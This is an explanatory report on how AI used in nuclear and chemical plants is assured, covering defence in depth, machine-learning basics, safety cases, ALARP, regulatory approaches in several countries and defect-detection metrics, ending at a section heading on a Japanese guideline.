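# Assuring AI performance, trust and security in safety-critical industrial plants

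## Hazardous plants and the AI used in them

A safety-critical industrial plant is one where a loss of control can kill people or contaminate land. Nuclear power stations are the best-known example; others include oil refineries, gas terminals, many chemical works and sites that store radioactive waste. In most countries the law requires the operator to show a regulator that the risks are under control. Engineers have studied artificial intelligence (AI) for these plants for several decades, and operators have recently begun to use it, mostly for tasks that do not directly control the plant. Most current AI learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody has specified in advance what it will do with each input. This makes it hard to show that the AI is safe, because the usual method starts from such a specification.

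In Britain, the dutyholder, usually the plant's licensed operator, carries the legal responsibility. A dutyholder may buy its AI from a contractor and pass some of the governance to that contractor. Even then, *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the British Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on trial discussions with four dutyholders, leaves legal accountability with the dutyholder.

### From a disturbance to an accident

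In a nuclear power reactor, a chain reaction in the fuel produces heat, and circulating water carries it away. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material left in the fuel continues to decay and produce heat. Just after shutdown, this heat is roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts. The heat output falls quickly, but the fuel needs cooling long after shutdown. If the cooling fails, the fuel overheats, its metal cladding breaks and radioactive material escapes.

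A different danger in some chemical plants is a reaction that overheats. For example, two liquids may react in a stirred vessel and give off heat, which is removed by cold water running through a jacket around the vessel. The jacket removes heat in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel and the water, but the reaction speeds up much more steeply, doubling with every 10 °C as a rule of thumb. Above a certain temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it, and the vessel warms at an increasing rate. Chemists call this a thermal runaway. Vapour and gas raise the pressure until a relief valve opens or the vessel bursts, releasing contents that may be toxic or flammable.

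Several layers of protection stand between an ordinary disturbance and either accident. Suppose the pump that feeds the vessel's cooling jacket begins to fail. The process control system detects the rising temperature and opens the cooling valve further, as it routinely does for small disturbances. If that is not enough, an alarm sounds, and an operator has some minutes to stop the feed of reactants or start a spare pump. If the temperature keeps climbing, an automatic shutdown system closes the feed valve at a fixed limit. If the reaction still runs away, containment limits the harm through a relief valve that discharges into a catch tank, a wall around the vessel, and distance from the nearest houses. A nuclear reactor has the same sequence of layers. Its automatic shutdown drops the control rods into the core, emergency cooling removes the decay heat, and in most designs a thick concrete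 building encloses the reactor.

A safety function is a task that the plant must perform to prevent an accident or limit its effects, such as stopping the chain reaction or removing heat. Defence in depth is the use of several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to harm. Operational technology is the computers and networks that measure and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computers. The control and alarm layers run on operational technology, and automatic shutdown does too in most modern plants.

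The layers have to be independent because a single fault can otherwise defeat more than one of them. Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses one such event in ten, and the shutdown system fails one time in a thousand. If these failures are independent, a runaway happens once in 10 × 10 × 1,000 = 100,000 years. Now suppose the alarm and the shutdown system share a temperature sensor, which is stuck one time in a hundred when the cooling fails. The stuck sensor defeats both layers, so a runaway happens about once in 1,000 years, however good the rest of the equipment is.

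The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) expect the same principle to hold for AI. Their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), offers principles and explicitly not requirements or guidance. It calls for independent and redundant layers so that a plant never depends exclusively on one of them, "no matter how robust". It also gives an example of AI that is outside all the layers but still affects them. An AI system analyses maintenance records for a nuclear station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unnecessary stops, each of which can force the reactor to shut down, so the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. In the arithmetic above, this AI leaves every layer as reliable as before but raises the number of times per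 year that the plant needs them.

### How a model acquires its behaviour

In a conventional shutdown program, an engineer writes the rule, such as "close the feed valve above 90 °C". In machine learning, the branch of AI behind most of the proposals for plants, developers supply examples and an algorithm derives the rule. X-ray inspection of welds is one of the uses that ONR discussed with dutyholders. For this use, developers collect radiographs and have experts label each one, for instance as "pore", "lack of fusion" or "no defect". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. The training algorithm runs the model on a radiograph, compares the output with the expert's label and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The trained model can then classify unlabelled radiographs.

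Developers use separate data to assess how well the model classifies radiographs. During training, they check it against validation data, for example to decide when to stop or which of several versions to keep. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the London consultancy wrote for ONR, notes that developers often draw these validation data from the training set. The final assessment requires test data that are completely independent of the training and validation data. A model that had merely memorised its training radiographs would score perfectly on them but might fail on the next weld. Validation data give a better estimate, but because the developers have already used them to choose the model, they also overstate its performance.

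Training with labels is called supervised learning. In unsupervised learning, a model trains on data without labels. It can learn the usual pattern of a pump's vibration and temperature readings, for example, and flag any departure from it. This suits equipment that seldom fails, because there are few examples of failure to train on. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward, such as points for every minute a temperature stays close to its target, and the algorithm searches, usually in a simulator, for the actions that produce the most reward.

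British regulators have so far mostly examined narrow machine learning, in which a model is trained on labelled examples for a single task and does not change with use. ONR limited its 2025–26 project to this type, explaining that an expert can look at a radiograph and see whether the model has marked a real defect, whereas the varied output of a general-purpose system is much harder to check.

A continuously learning system, by contrast, keeps adjusting to the data it receives in operation. This keeps it accurate through slow changes such as pipe fouling and sensor ageing, but it might also treat a slowly developing fault as normal. After months of operation, it is also no longer the same system that passed its tests. Adelard concludes that a dutyholder would have to show that every possible change of behaviour is safe, which is "likely to be infeasible in most cases".

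Language models, which produce text in answer to almost any request, are so large that hardly any plant operator could train one. Operators instead take a model that a supplier has already trained and adapt it with further examples or instructions. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a survey that the International Atomic Energy Agency published in September 2025, notes that the operator then sees less of the training data, can predict the model's behaviour less well, and may be more exposed to people who craft inputs to mislead it. A Chinese review of AI at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, *人工智能赋能核科技发展*, finds that the accuracy, robustness and safety of large models in key nuclear uses still need extensive, strict verification.

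### Automation and autonomy

Plants had protection systems that acted without human help long before machine learning, so a system that acts by itself does not necessarily use AI. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation carries out a specific task according to rules that people set in advance, as when a reactor protection system acts because a measurement has passed a defined limit. Autonomy is the capacity to "respond to situations that were not pre-programmed or anticipated" before the system went into service. An automatic shutdown can therefore take the most drastic action available in the plant without being autonomous, because an engineer can state exactly when it will act.

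Whether a system is autonomous does not depend on whether its model is fixed or continuously learning. A robot that steers through a contaminated building using a model frozen before delivery is autonomous, because nobody planned its route around the debris. A continuously learning model that only suggests a maintenance date is not, because an engineer makes the decision.

The three regulators judge a proposed use of AI by its degree of autonomy combined with the significance of a failure. The dutyholder has the most freedom where both are low. Where a failure could do serious harm but people have time to check the output, as with AI that helps to design or maintain a safety system, the danger is an unnoticed error, so the checking has to be thorough. The hardest case is where a failure could do serious harm and there is little or no time to check, as with the regulators' example of AI-optimised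 control and protection algorithms. The plant then depends on the AI working properly or on sturdier equipment that catches its failures.

### What plants use, and what they are still testing

ONR wrote in April 2026 that there were "only limited examples of deployment in operational applications", particularly where AI supports safety-related functions. It cited the IAEA survey, in which most proposed applications at nuclear plants were still pilots, so the remark describes 2025 more than late 2026. Language-model assistants for searching plant documents have spread fast since then. By October 2026 most of the 94 reactors in the United States had accepted an offer of AI, with these assistants the leading use, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). A search tool performs no safety function, so its success is no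 reason to revise what ONR wrote about AI that supports safety-related functions.

The other systems that the IAEA lists as in actual use also sort information or make forecasts for people to act on. Workers at a nuclear plant file a condition report whenever they find a leak, a worn part or a departure from procedure. At several plants, AI now helps to grade these reports by severity and identify trends across them. Another model predicts how much moisture the steam of a boiling water reactor will carry towards the turbine, where it can damage components and expose staff to more radiation. Operators use the forecast to plan fuel reloads and schedule operation. One utility uses AI to predict how the tasks in a maintenance shutdown depend on one another. None of these systems directly controls plant equipment, but their errors can still cause harm, since a report wrongly graded as minor can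 delay an important repair.

Some utilities have moved further than others towards predictive maintenance. They maintain equipment according to its measured condition instead of at fixed intervals, and the next step is to forecast when a component will fail. These forecasts build on anomaly detection. At Egypt's second research reactor, for example, researchers applied anomaly detection to the sensors of the core cooling system, with one neural network for each measured signal. A large gap between the network's estimate and the actual reading marks the sensor as faulty, and the estimate can then replace the reading. Replacing a reading calls for more caution than detecting a faulty sensor, because the monitoring system then uses a value that no instrument has measured.

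The most active area of AI trials is the analysis of inspection images. Ultrasonic and visual inspections of a reactor produce vast amounts of data, nearly all of it from undamaged metal, and tired inspectors miss flaws. Usually, an AI component flags suspicious regions and an expert judges them. According to the IAEA, some of these tools have reached field trials in ultrasonic examination of welds between different metals and of the points where tubes pass through the reactor vessel head.

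The British proposals would give AI a larger role. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station are considering a system that makes the first assessment of weld radiographs. A qualified radiographer would review every film in which the AI found a serious defect but only a sample of those it had cleared, so a person might never see a defect that the AI missed. Two operators of nuclear clean-up sites, Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, are looking at AI for radioactive waste. One proposed system would use a camera to identify particular items, and a conventional gamma detector would then check their radioactivity. Another would film drops of radioactive sludge, estimate from their shape how runny the sludge is, and advise the operator how full to fill a storage container. The data to train it did not yet exist when ONR reported. The companies are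 interested because of the possible savings, with estimates ranging from about £20 million on a typical new power station to between £100 million and £500 million for the sludge. ONR saw no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it based this on limited information and did not present it as a formal regulatory position.

Process optimisation mostly happens at the design stage, away from the running plant. In one study in the IAEA survey, researchers arranged the fuel in a reactor core using genetic algorithms, which vary and recombine candidate designs and keep the best. The resulting arrangements lasted 118 and 179 days longer between refuellings, but they also contained more fissile material, so the gain was not due to the arrangement alone.

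A single fault in a large plant can set off far more alarms than an operator can take in. Research in the petroleum industry and in reactor simulators found that expert systems, an older form of AI with hand-written rules, help greatly by grouping the alarms and leading the operator to the root cause. The IAEA adds that the operator must still be able to access the complete list of alarms.

Trained models rarely control hazardous plants directly. A reinforcement-learning controller has run a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant, but even people who sell AI to nuclear power plants resist the idea of using it to control reactors. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) quotes Lauderdale, the head of the document-search firm Atomic Canyon, as saying there was "no way in hell" AI should run a nuclear plant "right now".

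The most ambitious plan for control is China's "AI for ADANES", a road map for building AI into every stage of a new type of nuclear plant, from design to maintenance. The Institute of Modern Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented it on 17 July 2026. The plant is called the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). *给核燃料发掘“新矿藏”，让核废料重新发电* (叶 and 刁, 2026) explains how it works. An accelerator fires protons at about 80 per cent of the speed of light into a heavy target, which releases neutrons into a reactor that cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. When the beam stops, the chain reaction stops too, and air cooling that needs no power supply removes the decay heat.

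Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) divides the AI side into five parts: a common store of data, models of the plant that incorporate physical laws, control of the physical system, coordination of several AI agents, and continuous evolution. 第一财经's *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026) names the control task as keeping the beam steady over long periods. The beam feeds the chain reaction, so whatever controls the beam also affects the reactor's power. If "continuous evolution" means that models keep learning while the plant runs, the road map includes the type of system that Adelard thinks a dutyholder could rarely justify.

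So far this is only an announcement, with no test results for the AI, and the plant does not yet exist. Its test facility, CiADS, is under construction in Guangdong province. 叶 and 刁 report that the equipment is due to be installed by the end of 2028, with full power planned for 2030 and experiments with recycled fuel from 2031. Zhan Wenlong, who leads the project, told them that there are no mature foreign standards to adopt and that his team will have to work out the safety regulation along with the engineering.

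## What regulators mean by assurance

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can examine, that a system is safe and secure enough for a stated use. A developer may be confident in a model after watching it perform well for months, but a regulator needs evidence it can examine. Assurance applies only to the stated use, so evidence that a model can spot worn pump bearings gives no assurance that it can spot cracked pipes. "Enough" refers to a level of risk that the law accepts, so an assured system can still fail.

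Testing supplies some of the evidence for assurance. A test shows how a system behaved on the inputs tried, but someone must still explain why the plant's own inputs will give similar results. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product meets a written standard. A certificate for a temperature sensor is useful, but the certifier does not know where the plant will mount the sensor or what will happen if it sticks. Legal compliance does not guarantee safety, because a plant can meet every specific rule and still contain a hazard that no rule-maker foresaw. An operator can also break the law at a safe plant by failing to write down why it is safe.

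### From claim to evidence

A safety case is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a plant or system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. The evidence includes test results, maintenance records and calculations. The argument is the reasoning that shows how this evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that are easier to check.

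Take the pump that cools the chemical vessel in the earlier example. The operator wants a model to read the pump's vibration and advise when to service it. The existing safety case assumes that the cooling fails no more than once in ten years, so the top claim is that the model's advice will not make it fail more often. In its trial discussions with dutyholders, ONR split the case for an AI system into three smaller claims, which also fit the pump:

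- **The requirements are sufficiently defined.** The model must warn of a failing bearing at least 14 days ahead, say, because a replacement takes ten. Maintenance records and a list of the ways the pump can fail would support this.
- **The system meets the requirements initially.** The evidence would include tests on records of pump failures that the developers did not use in training.
- **The system meets the requirements in the future.** The operator would need a plan for comparing the advice with what fitters find when they open the pump, and for repeating the tests after a change.

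The argument can fail even when all the evidence is true. Suppose the test records come from pumps that carry clean water, while this one carries gritty river water. The records are weak evidence of how this pump wears, and an examiner who only checked them for accuracy would miss the problem.

AI makes the claim about requirements unusually hard to support. Adelard points out that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably program the task without AI. Developers therefore set a broad goal and rely on training data to specify the rest, but the data may not match what the designers intended.

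British nuclear policy calls for two kinds of evidence for computer-based safety systems, and Adelard expects the same for systems that contain AI. One is "production excellence", which shows that the developers followed accepted good practice at every step from specification to commissioning. The other comes from "independent confidence building measures", in which people outside the development team examine and test the finished system.

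AI weakens both. Developers have little settled good practice to follow, and following it may not keep errors out, because nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of a trained model. Independent examiners can check the surrounding program for crashes, but they can often test the model itself only from the outside. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software. The safety case then has to rest mainly on the AI system, meaning the component and the equipment, software and people around it.

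### Goals and rules

British safety law is largely goal-setting, which means it states what a dutyholder must achieve and leaves the method open. Its central test is that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning the dutyholder must keep reducing it until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. The idea goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway.

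As a rough example of the test, suppose the alarm and the shutdown system of the chemical vessel share a temperature sensor, so that a runaway happens about once in 1,000 years. If a runaway does harm valued at £10 million, the expected harm over the plant's remaining 20 years is 20/1,000 × £10 million = £200,000. If each sensor sticks one time in a hundred, giving each system its own sensor reduces the frequency to about once in 8,000 years and the expected harm to £25,000. The second sensor costs £20,000 and prevents £175,000 of expected harm, so the dutyholder has to fit it. A new shutdown system for £5 million could prevent at most the remaining £25,000. It would cost 200 times its benefit, which is grossly disproportionate.

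The law does not fix the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and real cases depend more on engineering judgement than on sums like these. Cost cannot justify accepting a risk above an upper limit, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, has long suggested should be a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public.

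For AI, the ALARP test requires a comparison with the alternatives, including the plant as it is now. ONR wants this comparison to cover the whole life of the system, and admits there is often little real-world data to base it on. It accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a while, provided the risk stays tolerable and ALARP. A dutyholder might add protective measures during the first months of operation and remove some once experience shows they are unnecessary.

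Prescriptive law specifies what the operator must do, and American nuclear rules are more prescriptive than British ones. For example, they have long required a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever a power reactor is running. A British dutyholder who wanted to leave the controls unattended would have to show that the risk was ALARP, whereas an American one would first need an exemption or a different rule. The US test of "adequate protection" also differs from ALARP, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally presumes that a plant has adequate protection if it meets the rules.

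The difference between the American and British approaches is one of degree. *Status report on regulatory criteria*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes NRC licensing reviews that judge a design against safety goals, using analyses of accident scenarios. British regulators often use established good practice to judge whether a dutyholder has met a goal, and that practice can work much like a rule. Good practice for AI is still emerging.

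### Significance of failure and autonomy

Regulators want more evidence for a system that controls a reactor than for a document search tool. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC place each AI system in one of four regions, based on how significant a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has.

| | People make the decision, with AI's help | AI makes the decision, with little or no human involvement |
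|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: thorough verification of every output before use | Region 4: the AI must work properly, or sturdier equipment must deal with its failures |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: the most freedom | Region 2: more maintenance, so that performance does not decline, and controlled changes |

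The regulators offer the chart as one way to think about risk and do not claim that it measures risk. Their example of the AI that recommends less turbine maintenance shows how easily a user could put a system in the wrong region. The AI appears to belong in region 1 because people remain in charge and a failure seems to matter little. An engineer decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the turbine generates electricity rather than protecting the reactor.

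Suppose that turbine stops force the reactor to shut down once a year, and that the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands. A shutdown then fails about once in 100,000 years. If the reduced maintenance doubles the number of turbine stops, a shutdown fails about once in 50,000 years, even though the protection system is unchanged. Whether this is significant depends on the plant. The user needs a hazard analysis of the whole plant to determine how the AI's errors would change the frequency of accidents, because knowing whether the turbine is safety equipment is not enough.

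The example also exposes a weakness in the other axis, because having time to verify an output helps only if some other source of information can show that it is wrong. The engineer has weeks to check the recommendation, but the extra turbine stops might only appear a year later, and until then there may be little to check the recommendation against. The regulators come close to this point when they ask whether a software tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether its output can be verified by other means.

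Using the same AI at several stations would add to the problem. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn of common-cause failure where reactors share an AI system. If ten stations follow the same bad advice, all ten place more demands on their protection systems in the same year.

### From information to full autonomy

Adelard divides autonomy more finely, into four levels based on how far the AI can plan and act by itself. The three regulators instead define autonomy by whether a system can deal with situations that nobody programmed it to handle.

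At the **information** level, the AI supplies facts and leaves their interpretation to the operator, as when a language model retrieves a procedure. Wrong facts are the obvious danger, but an omission can be harder to notice because the operator sees a plausible answer with no sign that a warning is missing. Adelard considers it fairly easy to justify a tool that only retrieves documents, but much harder to justify one that summarises them.

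At the **advice** level, the AI suggests an action, and nothing happens until a person accepts it. Adelard puts predictive maintenance and AI that helps design systems at this level, so the turbine AI belongs here. The reasons behind advice are much harder to check than a fact, which an operator can usually look up elsewhere.

**Limited control** means that the AI acts by itself within a narrow range. It might operate a single valve, or adjust a setting up to a fixed limit, while an operator watches and can overrule it. Engineers can list most of the ways such a system could fail, such as setting a flow too high or too low, but it is harder to predict when it will fail. A trained model may also overreact to small fluctuations in a sensor reading, so that a valve keeps opening and closing even though the process is steady.

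A system with **full autonomy** plans sequences of actions that affect several connected systems. Its developers can only specify goals to reach and conditions to avoid, and they may leave out a restriction that any person would take for granted. Nobody can list all the possible sequences in advance, so a supervisor can often only react once the plant is in an unsafe state. Adelard expects this level to remain limited to uses with no safety significance, or to cases where something outside the AI restricts what it can do, such as a robot in a closed room. It recommends that researchers first work out how to assure the three lower levels.

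The levels indicate how hard a system's behaviour is to understand, not how dangerous the system is. Advice about a reactor's protection system can matter far more than full control of a cleaning robot. An AI agent may also work at several levels at once, for example by answering questions about a pump while adjusting its speed.

### Three claims a dutyholder can make

A dutyholder can seldom show that the AI component itself is reliable enough, so the safety case needs another basis. Adelard identifies three top-level claims. A real case may use different claims for different hazards.

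The simplest case is that the plant can tolerate the AI's failure, so the rest of the system keeps working safely whatever the AI does. This may hold for a program that looks for trends in recorded data, if no operator bases a safety decision on its output. It may also hold for an AI that adjusts a process setting, if a mechanical stop keeps the valve within a range that engineers have shown to be safe. The engineers have to check every combination of settings within that range, because two values that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together.

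To satisfy the ALARP test in British law, however, the dutyholder must also show that the AI does the job better than the conventional alternatives. Showing that its failures are harmless is not enough. Adelard notes that a random number generator connected to the same valve would be just as harmless.

A dutyholder may instead claim that the AI could cause a hazard but that other components, such as automatic devices or people, prevent it. A conventional device usually cannot calculate the right answer, or the plant would have used it instead of the AI, but it can often detect a dangerous one. For example, a trip set at a fixed temperature can close the feed valve before a batch of chemicals runs away, even though it cannot determine the best cooling rate.

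The remaining claim is that the AI removes greater risks than it adds. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. A machine that takes over the work might damage the cabinet, but this risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers avoid. The claim is harder to make when the AI is only slightly better than existing equipment, and only in some conditions. Adelard doubts that such a marginal benefit could justify significant new ways to fail.

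The operator could defend the turbine AI on any of these grounds, with different evidence for each. The operator might show that even the AI's worst possible recommendation would hardly change the number of reactor shutdowns. If that is untrue, a fixed list of maintenance tasks that the AI may never remove could prevent the harm. Or the operator might argue that less maintenance means fewer mistakes by maintenance workers, and so fewer turbine stops overall. This argument is plausible, but it needs figures for both the mistakes avoided and the faults missed. Saving money on maintenance would not count as reducing risk.

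### The United States

American nuclear operators have no AI-specific rules to follow, but the general rules apply to plants that use AI. According to the Oak Ridge report, the regulatory framework does not explicitly address AI or autonomous control. Any digital equipment that runs AI must still meet the existing requirements for digital equipment.

In June 2023 the NRC began to examine whether its rules would work for AI. A contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, did the analysis, and the results appeared in October 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute started with the NRC's regulatory guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations, then looked for conflicts in the regulations. A regulation legally binds the operator, while a guide describes one acceptable way to comply with it.

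The NRC says the framework is "generally sufficient to accommodate" AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. The institute examined more than 500 guides and found potential gaps in 71. Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, lists the types of gap in slides from September 2025. Some guides imply that a person will carry out a step by hand. Others describe pre-startup tests that might leave out the AI, or set conditions for keeping a control room habitable that may not suit an autonomous plant.

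Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, also reports an internal NRC group's views on what should happen next. The contractor had recommended guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, designs that fail safely, and the testing of computations and predictions. The group compared nine ways to proceed and preferred new guidance in various forms, from a desk guide for NRC staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included making new regulations, relying on AI standards from professional bodies, and changing nothing.

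The NRC said its framework was sufficient, but its staff were still open to changing it. Dennis had already expressed both views publicly. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes him as calling the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt" and reports that the agency was considering more concise requirements.

The NRC's website now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in many places where it previously used "AI". The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026 and explains that both terms refer to the same technologies. Dickey's *AI by any other name* notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. A maintenance tool that the NRC calls SI is therefore no more capable than before, and the new name gives its operator no new duties.

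### Britain

A British nuclear operator needs a site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The licence conditions require the operator to have arrangements for producing safety cases and for controlling changes to the plant. These conditions apply whether or not a change involves AI. ONR's inspectors judge the results using its Safety Assessment Principles, which are guidance for inspectors and not law.

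ONR asked Adelard whether this arrangement would work for AI. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) found the principles "themselves strong", but considered that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation and further reasoning before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI. The later American finding was similar, although the two legal systems differ.

ONR then tried out its approach on possible applications in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies discuss a new technology before anyone applies for permission to use it. After a pilot in 2023, ONR ran a larger sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026 with the four dutyholders behind the weld and waste proposals. It also worked with the Environment Agency, HSE and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, and drew on AI specialists from the University of York and the testing company TÜV SÜD.

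For both uses, the participants started with two-hour online meetings and went on to draft parts of a mock assurance case in half-day sessions. They then met in person for a day to work on the hardest questions, such as whether evidence for a claim was likely to exist and how the AI compared with a conventional solution.

The main result, that ONR saw no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, is modest. The participants discussed designs and did not test whether a finished system met its safety requirements. Other steps in the work would also have caught some of the AI's errors, which made the proposals easier to accept. An independent regulatory team will assess any real application.

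ONR also concluded that goal-setting law can accommodate AI better than a rules-based system, where legislation and guidance need time to mature. That is plausible, but the sandbox did not test the same proposals under a rules-based system. The project also had a stated aim of accelerating the use of AI and received money from a government fund for that purpose. The evidence is therefore stronger for ONR's finding that nothing in British law rules out these uses than for its view that goal-setting law suits them better.

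### Other countries and industries

Acceptance in one country does not carry over to another. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC intend to bring their approaches closer together, but each may still assess a system that another has accepted. Wider cooperation has so far produced studies but no binding rules. For example, the NRC is working with the French regulator ASNR and the German safety organisation GRS on language processing for regulators, such as sorting written event reports from nuclear plants.

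The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has run an exercise similar to the British sandbox. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how regulators, operators and technologists from several countries wrote a mock case for an AI that detects anomalies in a nuclear plant's live data, then examined the case in two workshops. It covered safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards, which are the measures that prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

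The most difficult question was whether using AI could justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. If an AI detects problems earlier, the operator might argue that a smaller safety margin is enough. But the safety case would then depend on a program that had previously only informed the operator, and there would be less time to react if it missed a problem. The participants called for diverse and redundant barriers, such as rule-based programs or physical models that check the AI's output. They did not think explainability would be sufficient where the consequences were serious.

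The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. One high-risk group is AI used as a safety component in running certain infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Another is AI used as a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as some pressure equipment. Chemical production is not on the infrastructure list, so AI in a chemical plant is more likely to fall under the Act through the equipment it is part of.

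The Act broadly defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, its introductory text describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the installation or people. Under that narrower description, the turbine AI would probably not be subject to the high-risk duties, even if its advice led to more reactor shutdowns. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

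HSE regulates British chemical works and offshore oil and gas installations, and it took part in the weld discussions of the ONR sandbox. The main regulations for both date from 2015 and do not mention AI. Operators of the most hazardous chemical sites must submit a safety report showing that they have taken all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. An offshore installation cannot operate until HSE has accepted its safety case. AI that affects a major hazard would have to appear in these documents like any other equipment.

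Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, also applies rules that mostly state goals. Operators must reduce risk further unless the cost is significantly disproportionate to the benefit, a test close to ALARP. Where too little is known about a solution's effects, they must choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. This requirement was not written for machine learning, but it would count against a model with unpredictable failures if a better-understood alternative were available.

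### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Some critics consider the lack of AI-specific rules dangerous. Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* criticizes the United States for not updating its regulations for AI in nuclear power stations, "unlike other nuclear powers worldwide". The comparison is wrong at least for Britain, which also relies on its general nuclear law. "Unregulated" is also an overstatement, because American rules for protection systems still apply when those systems contain AI.

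The critics have a stronger point about evidence, because a general duty to be safe does not specify how many tests are enough or which data a developer must keep. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both the applicant and the reviewer find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. Goal-setting law has the same problem because it relies on good practice to show what a goal means in detail, and there is little good practice for AI. A British dutyholder can propose any method but may not know which one ONR will accept.

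Detailed legislation would also have drawbacks. Adelard warns that attempts to define good practice may quickly go out of date as methods of developing AI change. For example, a rule written for models that stay fixed after training might be useless for models that keep learning. Guidance is easier to revise than legislation, and it can start with uses that plants want. Participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency exercise reached a similar conclusion and proposed a group to develop technical guidance, including on how to validate AI and express its uncertainty.

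For narrow AI that informs or advises people, the case for keeping existing law and adding guidance is stronger. Neither the American gap analysis nor the British sandbox found a legal obstacle to such uses that would require new legislation. Systems that replace people are different because some existing rules assume people are present. If a rule requires a licensed operator at the controls, guidance cannot authorise an AI to fill that role. The regulator would have to change the rule or grant an exemption, and in either case decide what evidence could replace the operator's licence.

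## Measuring how well the AI performs

Suppose a refinery wants a model to find corrosion in photographs of its pipes. The claim that "the model finds corrosion" cannot be tested, because it does not state how much corrosion the model may miss. The operator has to work out that limit from conditions at the plant. Say that 20 places a year corrode so badly that they would leak before the next inspection, and that the safety case allows one such leak every two years. The model may then miss 0.5 places in 20, so it has to find 97.5 per cent of them. If workers on patrol also find 80 per cent of the places the model misses, it may miss 2.5 in 20 and needs to find only 87.5 per cent. The patrols may find less than 80 per cent, though, because corrosion hidden behind a bracket is hard for both the camera and the workers to see.

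### Missed defects and false alarms

A false negative is a real defect that the model misses, and a false positive is a reported defect that is not there. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 weld radiographs show a defect. The model flags 90 of those 100, but also 5 per cent of the 9,900 that show none.

| | Defect | No defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **Cleared** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
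| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real defects that the model finds, here 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged films that have a defect, here 90 out of 585, or 15 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all films that the model classifies correctly, here 95 per cent. Accuracy is a poor guide when defects are rare, because a model that cleared every film would be 99 per cent accurate without finding any defects.

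False negatives endanger people, since a weld with a missed defect goes into service and may leak. False positives mainly create extra work, because a radiographer has to read 495 films of sound welds, and any mistake that survives this check leads to the repair of a good weld. A guide from the standards body ASTM (2021) on software that helps inspectors recognise defects also treats a false positive as the less critical error. This ranking suits inspection, but in an automatic shutdown system a false positive stops the plant, which can itself be hazardous.

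Developers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. The model scores each film and flags those that score above a threshold the developers choose. This threshold sets the operating point, the balance between missed defects and false alarms. With a lower threshold, the same model might find 97 of the 100 defects but flag 15 per cent of the sound films. The radiographer would then read 1,582 films instead of 585, and the model would miss three defects instead of ten. ONR wants dutyholders to consider this balance when they write the system's requirements.

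### The Japanese guideline for refineries and chemical plants

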